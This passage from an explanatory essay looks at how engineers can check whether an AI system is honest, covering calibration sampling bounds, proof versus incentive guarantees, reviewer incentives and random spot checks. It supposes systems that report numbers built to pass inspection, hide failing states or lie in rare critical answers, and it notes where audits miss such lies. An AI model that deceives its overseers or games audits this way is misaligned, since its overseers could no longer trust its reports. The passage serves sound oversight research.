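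The engineer can rarely prove that a stated probability is right, but she can audit a sample. She draws questions at random from those the model actually answers, waits for the outcomes and compares them with the stated probabilities. With n independent answers, the chance that the observed frequency differs from the underlying one by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²) (Hoeffding's inequality). Setting this bound to 1% with ε = 0.05 gives n = ln(200)/0.005, or about 1,060. So if 90% of 1,060 randomly drawn answers are true, she can be 99% confident that the underlying share is between 85% and 95%.

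| What the engineer wants to establish, with 99% confidence | Scored answers needed |
|---|---|
| One frequency, to within 0.05 | 1,060 |
| Ten frequencies, one for each of ten confidence levels, all to within 0.05 | About 15,200 |
| One frequency, to within 0.01 | About 26,500 |
| A failure rate below 2 in 10,000, if she sees no failures | About 23,000 |

This is a verification guarantee, because the calculation doesn't depend on the model's goals. The guarantee requires that the model can't recognise the audited questions and that the outcomes are independent, unlike those of 1,060 forecasts about the same flood. It also applies only to the kinds of question she sampled, and only on average, so a few serious lies could easily fit within the margin of error.

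### Why these checks don't reach the belief

Suppose two systems give identical answers to every question. The first reports its own credences, while the second has different credences but reports the numbers it expects to pass inspection. Every proof, debate and calibration audit will give the same result for both, because these methods depend only on the answers. They can show that an answer is correct or that a set of probabilities is calibrated, but not that a system believes what it reports.

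Verifying honesty directly would require a definition of what it means for a network to believe something, precise enough to prove theorems about its weights. Nobody has produced one. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) explains that even for properties of behaviour alone, Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right verdict on every possible program. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that this doesn't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

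The current theorems about prover-estimator debate concern correct answers, so where no perfect answer exists, the debate could output anything. UK AISI would prefer a guarantee that the system gives its best guess. The institute's tentative definition of honesty is roughly that no program of limited size can tell the system's wrong answers from its right ones much better than chance. If a system knowingly gave wrong answers, such a program could presumably learn to pick them out. This definition is promising because it replaces a question about the system's beliefs with one about whether its errors are predictable, but testing it still requires a supply of correct answers.

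### Which guarantee to rely on

The argument for incentives is that people often can't write the specification that a proof needs. No proof can show that 30% was the right probability for a flood next year, but a proper scoring rule can score that forecast using only the outcome. A specification can also be incomplete. If the engineer's formula leaves out the effect of ice on the bearings, the sum-check protocol will still prove the count for that formula.

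The argument for verification is that an incentive won't work on a system with a stronger competing goal. A score loss of 9 × 10⁻¹³ wouldn't deter a system that gained even slightly from hiding one failing state. Larger penalties help only if the score influences what the system does. The soundness of a proof doesn't depend on that assumption, so demanding a proof seems clearly better where one is available and practical.

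Verification also relies on incentives when people are paid to do it. *It Takes Two* (2024) analyses this problem for blockchains, where participants earn fees for checking one another's work. If the prover is always honest, every check succeeds, so a checker who reports "success" without looking earns the same fee with less effort. People who review the work of a highly accurate AI system have much the same incentive. One remedy is to plant known errors and reward the reviewers who find them.

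The two approaches also work well together. The engineer could verify the scoring code, demand proofs wherever she has a specification, and score the remaining answers with a proper rule. She could then check a random sample of those answers thoroughly. The sample gives a score-seeking system a reason to be honest, and it can also catch a system with other aims. If such a system lies in 1% of its answers and can't tell which ones she will check, 300 thorough checks have a 95% chance of exposing at least one lie. They would probably miss a system that lied only once, in a critical answer. For a critical answer, she needs a proof, or a plan that doesn't depend on the answer being true.

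*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the UK AISI alignment team breaks a broad claim about safety into smaller ones and supports them with proofs or experiments. For a system trained by debate, a theorem could support the claim that answers at equilibrium are mostly correct. Experiments would be needed to show whether training had come close to an equilibrium.
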